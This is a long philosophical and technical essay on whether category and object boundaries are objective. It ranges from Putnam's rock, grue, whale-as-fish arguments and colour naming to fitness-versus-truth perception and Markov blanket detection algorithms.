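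His example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. From 12:00 to 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. If its states in the seven successive minutes are s₁ to s₇, we can define a new state a as being in any of s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a state b as being in any of s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, exactly as the machine does. The same method works for any other automaton, including one that is supposed to describe a mind.

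Putnam was arguing about minds, but a and b are also categories, and a model that uses them fits the rock perfectly. If they are as good as "glider" and "block", then category boundaries are up to whoever draws them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's construction doesn't account for what the rock would have done in other conditions. A real automaton goes from A to B whenever it is in A. The rock did so in the conditions of those seven minutes, but a passing lorry might have put it into a state that is on neither list. An automaton may also have states C and D that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's construction gives the rock nothing that corresponds to them. Chalmers does not object that a and b are unnatural states, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

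Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. If the rock contains a clock (a part that runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens) and a dial (a part that stays wherever it is set), it meets the stricter standard for any automaton that takes no input. For an automaton with inputs, an object must produce the right outputs for its inputs, but a dial and a record of past inputs are otherwise enough. Chalmers concludes that automata whose states have no parts are too simple to meaningfully constrain an object's internal organization.

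He therefore turns to machines whose states are made of parts, each in its own region of the object and free to vary independently. The Game of Life is such a machine, since each cell has its own place and the rule has to hold for every combination of neighbours. Faking one is very hard, because every region would have to store a record of what had happened in all the others. With just three parts, the object would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

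Chalmers admits that an object that did grow like this would satisfy his definition, although it shouldn't. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) falls back on the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the sequence of states that an automaton actually goes through. That may be enough for an argument about minds, but it helps little an agent trying to predict something, because nobody can tell whether the rock's next state belongs with a or with b without first working out what the automaton does next.

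### Counting the decoder

In the case of the rock, all the computation is in the list that translates its states. Aaronson makes the same point about a waterfall. With suitable labels for its states, the water flowing over Niagara Falls computes good chess moves. But playing chess this way would require a program to encode the position as a state of the water and decode the result into a move, and that program would almost certainly be solving the chess problem on its own. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall.

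So the decoder's length and running time have to go on the bill. Suppose someone wants to read the earlier 4,000-step run of the Game of Life off a rock. The list has to give the whole grid for each of the rock's 4,000 states, so it is as long as the full record of the run and thousands of times longer than the rule and the starting grid. The rock contributes only the line number, which any clock could supply. (Millhouse, in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, similarly ranks rival interpretations of a physical system by the Kolmogorov complexity of the mapping.)

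A measure of an encoding's usefulness has to count both the decoder's length and its running time. A program that tries every key is a short decoder for the encrypted photograph but is too slow, while a giant table of answers is fast but too large. Someone who has the key has a decoder that is both short and fast, so the same encrypted file is useful to them. Usefulness also depends on how much data there is. A 10,000-bit decoder that saves one bit per observation needs 10,000 observations to make up for its own length, and after a million it has saved a net 990,000 bits.

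The same accounting helps with an older problem. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what the things or relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Someone might claim, for example, that a thousand unseen things stand in some relation that orders them from first to last. Any thousand pebbles would satisfy this claim, because we could list them in any order and "comes earlier in the list" would be such a relation. We therefore learn from the claim only that there are enough things. Newman's objection applies equally to the claim that a neural network's internal states mirror the world under some mapping or other.

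Newman's relation looks less impressive once we count the information needed to specify it. There are 1000! ways to order a thousand pebbles, so a list that picks out one of them takes log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 bits. "Is heavier than" takes a few words and a pair of scales, and it also gives a place to the thousand-and-first pebble, which the list does not. But this answers Newman only by giving up Russell's position. Someone who prefers "heavier than" to the list is relying on more than pure structure, because they already have a short way to pick out weight.

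### Grue and the choice of language

Whether a relation or a category has a short description depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds miners first dig up in 2101 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

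Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter description depends on which words a language starts with. In English, "grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which is "grue" with the two colours swapped, would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Their definition of "green" would mention the date, so an agent that used their language and preferred short descriptions would prefer "grue".

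Some philosophers, following Lewis, answer that green is the more natural property in any language. A more modest answer is that an agent with ordinary sensors needs less equipment to detect green. A machine that picks out green stones needs a light sensor, while one that picks out grue stones also needs a calendar and a record of when people examined each stone. Grue speakers can describe the sensor as a device that will switch from detecting grue to detecting bleen in 2100, but this description doesn't change which machine contains a calendar. Green's advantage does depend on how the agent is built, since an agent whose sensor was going to change in 2100 would need a calendar to keep track of green.

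Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of a description's form, while success at prediction is a property of what the description does. Any link between them therefore depends on how the agent interprets the form. He writes that the two could in theory be unrelated, but that in practice they are linked.

There is a theorem that limits how much the language can matter. Take any two general-purpose programming languages, and let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each. Then

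|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x. This is the invariance theorem, and its proof is short. Write an interpreter in the first language that runs programs in the second. Every program in the second language now works in the first as well, once the interpreter goes in front of it, so it gets longer by the length of the interpreter and no more. The same argument works the other way round.

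With enough data, the constant stops mattering. Suppose that in the grue speakers' language "emeralds are green" takes 50 more bits to state than "emeralds are grue", and that both theories allow a 1 percent chance of error on each stone. After 2100, each green emerald takes about 6.6 more bits to encode under the grue theory than under the green theory. After eight of them, the green theory gives the shorter total description, even in the grue speakers' language.

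But eight emeralds in 2100 don't help someone deciding in 2026, and C can be far larger than 50. Describing the two patches of pixels that moved together as one object instead of two saved 100 bits, but an interpreter usually takes thousands, so the theorem doesn't rule out another general-purpose language reversing that result. In an extreme case, someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints one particular string of a million random bits. The constant between this language and an ordinary one would be close to a million bits. Counting the length of the language as well doesn't solve the problem, because the language has to be described in some other language, which also has to be chosen. The same budget T also allows different computations in different languages, because an interpreter slows programs down.

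The million-bit trick works only for someone who has already seen the string. Evolution, engineers or earlier learning set most of an agent's coding language before its data arrive. Since very few strings have short descriptions in a language fixed in advance, an agent that saves 100 bits can be practically certain that its data are not noise. But it cannot conclude that its way of dividing up the data is the only good one, because an agent with another language, also fixed in advance, might save as much with different boundaries.

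### A relation between data and agent

Whether an encoding is useful for a budget T therefore depends on the data, what the agent already knows, and its coding language. The encrypted photograph is the same string for everyone, but only people with the key can read it, even if everyone owns the same model of computer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve secrecy. A trading model can learn a lot from a simulated market about how crises unfold, but if it also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can fall sharply. For neural networks, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds two more factors, the learner's built-in biases and the range of functions it can express.

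Whether an encoding is useful also depends on the system being predicted. The same kinds of network, with the same budget, found a great deal of structure in rule 54 and none in rule 30.

That leaves a relation between the two. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) take this view of what makes something worth learning in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They measure it by how much it helps to compress everything the learner already has. The 128-bit key illustrates this. The key is incompressible noise by itself, but an agent that has already stored the encrypted photograph can use it to compress that photograph from a million bits to about 300,000.

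A relation can still be objective. Whether a ladder reaches a window depends on the ladder and the window, not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once the data, the agent's hardware, its coding language, its prior knowledge and T are fixed, either some decoder within the budget shortens the description or none does, and the agent cannot change that by deciding to see the data differently. Two agents can disagree about which encoding is useful and both be right, but only if they differ in one of these respects.

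## How purposes move the boundaries

Two agents with the same data, hardware, coding language, prior knowledge and computing time can still divide the world differently if they have different tasks. A bounded agent has to discard some detail, and its distortion function, which measures how bad each kind of error is, determines what it discards. For an animal or a robot, how bad an error is depends on what the agent is trying to do.

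### Four berries and one bit

A forager comes across four sorts of berry, all equally common: red and edible, red and poisonous, blue and edible, blue and poisonous. It examines each berry once and later has to act from memory, with room for only one bit per berry. Recording the exact sort would take two bits, so it has to group the sorts. It can pair them by colour, by edibility, or by putting red edible berries with blue poisonous ones and red poisonous berries with blue edible ones.

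All three groupings keep 1 bit of information about the berry. A forager that only wanted to name the exact sort would be wrong half the time with any of them, so compression alone gives it no reason to prefer one grouping over another.

A task determines which of the tied groupings the forager should use. If it has to report colours, with a loss of 1 for a wrong colour and 0 for everything else, it should group by colour. If it has to decide what to eat, it should group by edibility. With either grouping, the forager does no better on the other task than by tossing a coin.

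Now suppose colour matches edibility 90 percent of the time. Red edible and blue poisonous berries each make up 45 percent of the total, and red poisonous and blue edible berries each make up 5 percent.

| Grouping | Colour errors, traits unrelated | Eating errors, traits unrelated | Colour errors, 90% match | Eating errors, 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By colour | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| By edibility | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
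| By whether the traits match | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The purpose still decides which grouping is best, but a forager that groups by colour now makes only 10 percent errors when it eats. The correlation in the world has made one boundary serve both tasks fairly well. The third grouping remains useless for both, and it now keeps only 0.47 bits about the berry. (A botanist studying berries with misleading colours might still want it.)

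These percentages weight all eating errors equally. Suppose instead that eating a poisonous berry is twenty times as bad as missing an edible one. By eating ten red berries, the forager would gain nine meals and lose the equivalent of twenty, so it should leave them all, and the blue ones too. Grouping the berries by colour is then again useless for deciding what to eat, although the berries haven't changed. How far a correlation lets one boundary serve two purposes therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

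### When the task supplies the only boundary

People remember an object's size as closer to the average for its category than it was. *Efficient Data Compression Leads to Categorical Bias in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (Bates and Jacobs, 2019) suggests that such errors come from memory making good use of its limited capacity.

They trained neural networks on 10,000 drawings of an artificial plant, with every combination of 100 leaf widths and 100 leaf angles. A network compressed each drawing into a memory code of limited capacity, rebuilt the drawing from the code, and judged whether a second drawing belonged to the same category, narrow-leaved or wide-leaved. Confusing the two categories carried a heavy penalty. With little capacity, the networks rebuilt all the plants in each category almost identically, so the rebuilt drawings changed abruptly at the category boundary. With more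 capacity, the networks also kept details within each category.

The widths of the drawings run evenly from one end to the other, with no gap at that boundary, so the boundary comes only from the task. Memories can also cluster without such a task. In a simpler calculation, Bates and Jacobs used data with two natural clusters and penalised only the size of the error, with no reference to categories. Low capacity again pulled memories towards the middle of each cluster. Someone who saw only an agent's sorted memories therefore couldn't tell whether the groups came from the world or from the agent's goals. The comparison with people is only qualitative so far.

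An agent's goals can also define which situations it distinguishes. In Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin's *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), two courses of experience count as the same state if the agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer either. For a rat that only wants to leave a maze, two plans with the same chance of reaching the exit count as the same state, even if they use different passages. The rat can't detect tiny differences in probability, so plans whose chances differ by less than some threshold ε also count as the same.

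Amir and colleagues apply this to a simulated agent in a corridor, with food in one stretch and an unpleasant puff of air in another. The agent's goal yields three states: more likely to reach the food, more likely to reach the puff, and about equally likely to reach either. When they moved the food, the agent could no longer get into the food state with a single small change to its behaviour. Their algorithm then added a fourth state as an intermediate step between the old behaviour and the new goal. This state depends on the goal and on how much the agent can change its behaviour at once, and nothing in the corridor marks it off.

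### Whether a whale is a fish

In his 2014 essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (released as audio by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that there would have been nothing "wrong, false, or incorrect" in the ancient Hebrews calling a whale a fish, even if they had sequenced the genome of every sea animal. He was answering some atheists who call it a mistake that the Bible says a big fish swallowed Jonah, because whales aren't fish.

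Alexander imagines King Solomon with one ministry for *dag*, the creatures of the sea, and another for *behemah*, the beasts of the land. The ministry of *dag* handles whales because its officials deal with boats and fishermen. A contributor to the discussion thread *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others* points out that a Ministry of Mammals would have served Solomon badly. Alexander also compares categories to national borders, saying in a passage quoted in the blog post *Borders Are Subjective* that there is "no one correct border between Israel and Palestine". He thinks the choice of border could lead to war or peace, but that no choice would be false.

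The programmer Zack Davis replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He accepts that sailors had a good use for a word that covered salmon, sharks and dolphins. Dolphins and fish evolved similar bodies separately, so someone who knows only that dolphins live in the water can correctly predict that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But 97 percent of known fish species lay eggs, and someone who expects the same of dolphins will be wrong.

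Davis pictures each animal as a point in a space with one dimension for every property. Dolphins lie near fish along some dimensions and near mammals along others. He illustrates this with the point [1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2], which is close to [1, 2, 2, 1] in its first two numbers and to [8, 9, 9, 10] in its last two. An agent's values may determine which dimensions it attends to, but where the clusters lie depends on the animals. For Davis, a category is wrong if it captures no such structure or leads to worse predictions than another would.

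His follow-up, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, defends the mammal grouping by arguing that genetic relatedness produces many similarities at once. That is a good reason to group dolphins with horses, but it doesn't justify the everyday word "fish". A trout is more closely related to a whale than to a shark, so any branch of the family tree that contains both trout and sharks also contains whales. People who exclude whales from the fish are combining ancestry with other features, such as gills.

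The philosopher John Dupré, by contrast, doubts in The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* that anyone could have shown the old folk category to be wrong. In his view, whales used to be fish, and they are no longer fish because almost all educated people are now confident that they aren't.

Part of this dispute comes from treating words and categories as the same thing. Davis imagines two clusters of things, one centred on [1, 2, 3] and the other on [2, 4, 6]. Someone announces that a single word, "Foo", will now cover both. If they think in terms of the merged category, and the clusters are equally common, then on learning that a thing is a Foo they should predict the average second and third numbers, 3 and 4.5, which fit neither cluster. If they see that the first number is 2 and correctly predict 4 and 6, they are still using two categories and have only changed the word. Similarly,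 a sailor can call a whale a fish and still expect it to come up for air. Alexander's case is strongest for words, and Davis's is strongest for the categories people use to make predictions.

### Predicting well and liking the prediction

Davis distinguishes two ways that purposes can enter a model. An agent can care how well the model performs on particular data, or it can care about features of the model itself. A political map may leave out every mountain because its users want to know about countries. But a mapmaker who leaves Everest off a physical map because their sister died there makes the map worse at showing terrain. Likewise, "poison" is a useful category only to someone interested in what chemicals do to living bodies, but that doesn't justify avoiding the word because the manufacturer might sue.

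Rate–distortion theory doesn't draw this distinction. The cost of representing x as x̂ could be

d(x, x̂) = e(x, x̂) + g(x̂),

where e measures how badly the two disagree and g measures how unpleasant the agent finds its own version. The mathematics works just as well with g included. A mapmaker with a large enough g would minimise total cost by leaving out Everest. Davis's distinction is therefore an extra requirement, that g should be zero. The reason for it is practical. An agent that wants a better world needs an accurate picture of the present one in order to find out how to improve it, and g makes that picture less accurate.

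He gives a numerical example of the harm in choosing labels because they are pleasant. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. An applicant can then infer from the title whether the pay is low or high, and title and pay share 0.92 bits of information. Employers notice that people like grand titles, so they give them to half of the low-paid workers. Title and pay now share only 0.25 bits. The new titles still predict the wording on workers' business cards, but little else that an applicant would care about.

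Some readers objected that money, marriages and mortgages wouldn't exist if people didn't treat things as such, so these categories help to create what they describe. Others said that people also use words to coordinate. A legal age limit of eighteen, for example, fits maturity poorly, but everyone can apply it in the same way. Davis allows for something like this, noting that people may settle on a boundary because it is easy to agree on, even if another fits the data better.

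A harder objection is that an agent can redescribe a liking for a label as an interest in some property. The grieving mapmaker could claim to be mapping "places I can bear to see", which is a real property of places. Davis would answer that this property is "thin", meaning it predicts hardly anything else. But thinness is a matter of degree, and investigators sometimes need a thin category. An ecologist who suspects that only grey animals with large ears can escape a new predator has good reason to group those animals together. So the distinction is clear for Everest and the lawsuit, but not for every case.

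*Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others* contains an objection to Alexander that categories made for human convenience don't lead to knowledge. The objector's example is the nine *graha* of ancient Hindu astronomy: the five planets visible to the naked eye, the Sun, the Moon, and the two points where the Moon's orbit crosses the Sun's apparent path. The list was sensible for predicting eclipses, which happen when the Moon is near one of those points, but the nine have no common explanation of the kind that Kepler found for the planets. A reply in the same thread is that understanding the universe is one purpose among others, and that Alexander never said the choice was completely arbitrary. This seems right, but it concedes to the objector that once explanation is the purpose, people can't decide for themselves which categories will serve it.

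### Colour words

The range of hues has no obvious gaps, and languages divide it differently, so it seems plausible that people simply chose the boundaries between colour words. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby tested whether efficient compression could explain these boundaries. They used records of how speakers of 110 languages, mostly from small non-industrial societies, named 330 coloured chips, and added data for English.

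In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to reconstruct the colour from that word. The speaker's idea of the colour, M, is a slightly blurred region around one chip, W is the word, and U is the colour itself. An ideal naming system minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

The first term measures the vocabulary's complexity as the amount of information the words carry about the speaker's meaning. The second measures accuracy as the amount of information the words give the listener about the colour, and β sets the weight on accuracy. When β is close to 1, a few broad categories are enough. A higher β requires more categories.

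The researchers calculated the ideal systems and fitted a single number, β, to each language. On average, the real languages were within about 0.2 bits of the theoretical limit, and their category boundaries resembled those of the ideal systems. The researchers also made artificial languages by shifting all of a real language's boundaries around the colour circle. The artificial languages generally did worse than the original, even though they had the same number of words and similarly shaped categories.

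This is good evidence that colour boundaries aren't arbitrary. It doesn't show that they exist apart from human beings, because the model's distances between colours come from human vision. An animal with different eyes would have different distances and probably different ideal boundaries. The model also depends on how often people want to talk about each colour, which the researchers estimated from the naming data instead of from recorded conversations. The purpose here is to tell someone else which colour you mean, and a painter or a fruit picker might need other boundaries.

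### The bruised apple

A person's needs change within a day, much faster than their language does. The neuroscientists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller argue in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* that the brain's categories change with those needs. Their proposal, described in Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World*, is that the brain starts by predicting what the body will need to do, using memories of similar situations, and that this prediction shapes how it categorises what the senses deliver. On the older view, the brain first gathers the features of an object and compares them with stored templates, and only then identifies the object as, say, a cat.

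If something scratches your leg while you are calm and somewhere safe, you may ignore it. If you are nervous and walking through tall grass in a strange place, you are likely to take the same scratch for an insect bite or a snake. Similarly, a bruised apple is food to someone exhausted and hungry, but a poor piece of fruit to someone who has just eaten.

Barrett and Miller's evidence is mostly about the brain's wiring and electrical activity:

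- Connections that carry signals back from deeper regions greatly outnumber those that carry signals forward from the senses. In the visual cortex, the share is about 90 percent.
- Signals from the senses pass from many small, sparsely connected neurons to fewer, larger and better connected ones, which compresses them.
- Recordings from Miller's laboratory show waves of activity carrying information about goals and plans, which meet and combine with waves carrying information from the senses.

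These findings fit the idea that expectations affect perception from an early stage, but they don't establish that the expectations are mainly about the body's energy needs. A count of connections doesn't show what the signals are for, and many of the signals could help direct attention or sharpen an image. Barrett and Miller also hypothesize that the predictions originate in the limbic core, a set of deep structures closely linked to the regions that monitor hunger and temperature. Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, told Quanta Magazine that this departs from most work on visual categories, which looks for the source in the cortex. Barrett says that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary because signals constantly flow in both directions.

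The apple example also depends on what counts as a category. Barrett told Quanta Magazine that to categorise is to treat different things as alike for the occasion. By that definition, someone who eats the bruised apple when hungry and leaves it when full has put it in two categories. But they may have perceived the apple the same way both times and made different decisions about it. An experiment could test this by keeping the fruit the same, varying how hungry people are, and measuring how well they tell one fruit from another. If hunger changes only what they eat, it has moved a boundary in their behaviour rather than in their perception.

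### Fitness against truth

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, goes much further. His interface theory of perception compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen. A blue, rectangular icon lets someone open a file, although the file is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman thinks evolution similarly gave us objects in space and time as a convenient way to act on a reality that may be nothing like them.

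His argument relies on the fact that more of something isn't always better. Suppose a lizard can detect eight levels of warmth in rocks but has only one bit to represent them. Levels 3 to 6 are good for basking, and the others are too cold or too hot. If the lizard separates the cooler half (1 to 4) from the warmer half (5 to 8), each half contains two good levels and two bad ones, so the bit is useless for basking. If it puts 3 to 6 in one category and everything else in the other, it can always tell good rocks from bad ones. The second split is better for basking, but with it the lizard cannot tell the coldest rock from the hottest.

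Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compare two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. The "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused a signal, and then acts as if that state were certain. The "Fitness-only" strategy rates each signal x by its average payoff,

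F(x) = Σ p(w | x) f(w),

where p(w | x) is the probability of world state w given the signal and f(w) is the payoff in that state. If a rustle in the grass is the wind 60 percent of the time and a snake 40 percent of the time, Truth acts as if it were the wind, while Fitness-only takes account of the snake.

Prakash and colleagues then ask how often Fitness-only would drive Truth to extinction if every possible payoff function and every prior probability over states of the world were equally likely. The answer is at least

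(n − 3)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of different signals. With 21 signals that is 90 percent, and with 201 it is 99 percent.

The theorem depends on some strong assumptions. Treating all payoff functions as equally likely gives great weight to worlds in which neighbouring amounts of warmth or water have unrelated effects on an animal. In nature, a slightly warmer rock is usually about as good as its neighbour. The Truth strategy is also a weak comparison, since it discards every possibility except the most probable one. An animal that accurately estimated all the probabilities and weighed them by the payoffs would do exactly as well as Fitness-only, because it would be doing the same calculation. The theorem therefore shows only that acting on a single best guess is a bad policy. It doesn't show that accurate perception is useless, and it gives little support to related arguments against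 believing in ordinary objects.

The payoffs also stay the same throughout, which matters most for the lizard. Suppose it now wants a cool place for its eggs, at level 4 or below. The category that was perfect for basking contains two suitable levels and two unsuitable ones, as does the other category. A separate bit for each goal would solve the problem, but ten unrelated goals could take ten bits. Recording the exact level takes three bits, which is enough to answer any question about warmth.

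Marlene Berke and colleagues make this argument in *Flexible goals require that inflexible perceptual systems produce veridical representations* (2022). Their example is a stick, which looks much the same whether a person wants to burn it or fight with it. They ran evolutionary simulations in which selection rewarded only fitness. As one fixed perceptual system had to serve more independent goals, the difference between the fittest systems and the accurate ones disappeared.

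Their argument requires perception to stay fixed while goals change. If hunger and fear can retune perception from moment to moment, as Barrett and Miller propose, an animal could use a different set of convenient categories for each goal and would have less need for an accurate set. How much real brains retune is an empirical question, and retuning takes memory, because the animal has to store all the different settings. The simulations also begin with a world that the researchers had already described using certain quantities. They show when selection favours tracking those quantities accurately, but they don't explain why an animal should divide its world into them.

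## Boundaries as statistical separation: Markov blankets

One proposal defines objects by their statistical separation from their surroundings, without referring to an agent's goals or coding language. For example, the inside of a coin and the rest of the room affect each other only through the coin's surface. Someone who knew everything that happened at the surface would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the room. The surface variables that separate the inside from the room form the coin's Markov blanket.

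Write z for the inside, b for the blanket and s for everything else. Then b separates z from s if

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

This is the same conditional independence as between two tosses of the trick coin once we know which kind of coin it is. Most definitions add that b must be the smallest set that works, since otherwise a blanket could include almost everything. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988. Statisticians use blankets to work out which variables they can ignore.

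### The blanket of a single node

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A doctor's hammer stretches a muscle, neurons in the spinal cord respond, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, and a third person could kick it. In this network each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
doctor's intention     patient's intention
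        |                      |
        v                      v
   hammer blow         command from brain
          \              /
           v            v
          spinal neurons      someone's kick
                    \          /
                     v        v
                    leg movement
```

The blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The spinal neurons have two parents, the hammer blow and the command from the brain. Their only child is the leg movement, whose other parent is the kick. These four nodes are the blanket, and the two intentions lie outside it. If you know whether the hammer struck, you learn nothing more about the neurons from what the doctor intended.

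The blanket includes the kick, even though the kick has no effect on the neurons, because knowing a common effect makes its independent causes informative about each other. Suppose the neurons fire half the time, someone independently kicks the leg half the time, and the leg moves if either happens. When the leg moves, the chance that the neurons fired is two in three. If you then learn that nobody kicked the leg, the neurons must have fired, whereas if somebody did, the chance falls back to one in two.

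Every node in the network has a Markov blanket. The blanket of the brain's command consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer blow. The rule determines the blanket of any chosen node, but not which node to choose.

### From nodes to things

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets part of his free energy principle, a general theory of things that persist. Roughly, the idea is that if a system keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, we can describe its inside as if it were inferring what lies beyond its blanket.

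In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affected each other only at short range. He took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside and traced their parents, children and co-parents, which make up the Markov blanket. The blanket particles surrounded those eight, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles were densely packed and their forces were short-range. They also point out that Friston's network included only electrochemical influences, and that he did not justify leaving out the simulation's Newtonian forces.

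A blanket made of fixed particles cannot follow a flame, which moves on to new fuel, or Wentworth's flower, which replaces its molecules. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, therefore let the blanket move. They work within Friston's framework but concede that a blanket indicates only "a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems—and nothing else". Where each point interacts with its neighbours, every point has a blanket at every moment, so a stretch of cold fuse has one, and so does the flame. Beck and Ramstead choose among these blankets by looking for the partition that gives the whole system the simplest dynamics.

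### How the detection algorithm works

1. The input is a record of many small elements over time, such as the angle of each ball in a row or the temperature at each point on a fuse.
2. The model summarises the whole system with three small groups of hidden variables, s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside. The environment's next state may depend on s and b, and the inside's next state on b and z, but neither may depend directly on the other. The boundary may depend on all three.
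3. Each element gets a label at each moment: environment, boundary or inside. Its measurements then depend only on the hidden variables for that label. Labels can change, but an element cannot pass from inside to environment without first belonging to the boundary.
4. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the hidden variables and the hidden variables from the labels, and it adjusts the rules of motion as it goes.
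5. Beck and Ramstead run the procedure at least ten times and keep the result with the highest score. The score approximates how probable the data are under the model, averaged over the model's possible settings. Bayesian model selection of this kind penalises needless complexity, because a model that could have produced many different records gives less probability to the one that occurred.

The last step is close to the two-part code, in which the shortest total description is also the most probable model. The blanket condition limits the possible partitions, and the algorithm selects among them by something very like compression.

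In this model, the two sides of a boundary are independent given the boundary's whole history, but not necessarily given its present state alone. Suppose two rooms exchange heat only through a corridor. If the corridor was hot an hour ago, both rooms may still be warm now, so their temperatures can be related even given the corridor's present temperature. To make them independent, we would need to know the corridor's past temperatures as well.

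### Four tests

Beck and Ramstead first tried the algorithm on Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method with fixed blankets found one object, centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the stationary balls as the environment. The boundary contained balls only briefly, during collisions. In the second most common result, the stationary balls were the boundary, the swinging balls on one side were the object, and those on the other side were the environment. Beck and Ramstead say that people also see the cradle in these two ways, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls.

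For the burning fuse, they simulated 200 flames and recorded temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points. The algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object, with a boundary at its front and back, and assigned both burnt and unburnt fuse to the environment. In one run the flame died out, and the object disappeared with it. Some attempts instead labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, but these scored lower. Oddly, the hidden variable for the inside of the object tracked how much heat the flame released, while the flame's position showed up mainly in the variable for the environment.

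The Lorenz attractor is the path of a single point that circles one of two loops and switches between them chaotically. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left loop, "environment" near the right loop and "boundary" on the way across. This divides the point's behaviour sensibly, but it separates two phases of one thing's motion rather than a thing from its surroundings.

Something similar happened with the simulated cell, in which a random soup of particles forms a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably say there was one membrane that changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as they moved.

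These results show that one procedure can follow boundaries through moving and changing material, which fixed blankets could not do. Success was judged mostly by looking at the labels and seeing whether they matched human intuition, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the boundaries are right in any stronger sense. Beck and Ramstead also say that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats everything nonlinear as noise and soon loses track of the labels when no new data come in.

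### Where the choices enter

The algorithm needs no labelled examples, but people made several decisions before it ran:

- **What to observe.** The fuse data had temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point. A record of the fuse's colour or weight might have favoured another partition.
- **What kind of model to fit.** Beck and Ramstead used linear dynamics, which affects what counts as simple.
- **How many objects to allow.** They set a maximum of 11 for the cell, and restricted the model in a way that encouraged compact objects.
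- **What to prefer.** Their score rewards simple dynamics for the whole system. For the cradle and the fuse, repeated runs produced more than one partition, and the score decided between them.

Such choices matter less when the data clearly favour one partition. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) added a penalty to the score for boundaries that fail a designer's requirements, and tested a simplified version on simulated cups with 30 measuring points each. When the points were almost identical, the requirements for an espresso cup produced a boundary of six points and those for a travel mug a boundary of three, in all five runs. Another test gradually raised the target temperature for the outside of a cup. The boundary stayed at two points up to 76°C, then jumped to 11 at 80°C. If the data favour one partition strongly enough, the requirements can no longer change it, though they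 can still change the behaviour the model predicts for the surface.

Possati's penalty has nothing to do with how well the model fits, like the mapmaker's dislike of seeing Everest on the map. A designer deciding what to make has good reason to include the penalty, but someone trying to find the surface of an existing cup does not.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg and colleagues accuse researchers of mistaking a property of their models for a property of the world, which is the main reason the paper drew 35 published commentaries. They distinguish two meanings of "Markov blanket". A Pearl blanket is a set of nodes in a statistical model that helps the model's user make calculations. A Friston blanket is a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. They accept that Friston blankets might exist but argue that the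 mathematics of Pearl blankets can't establish this without further metaphysical premises.

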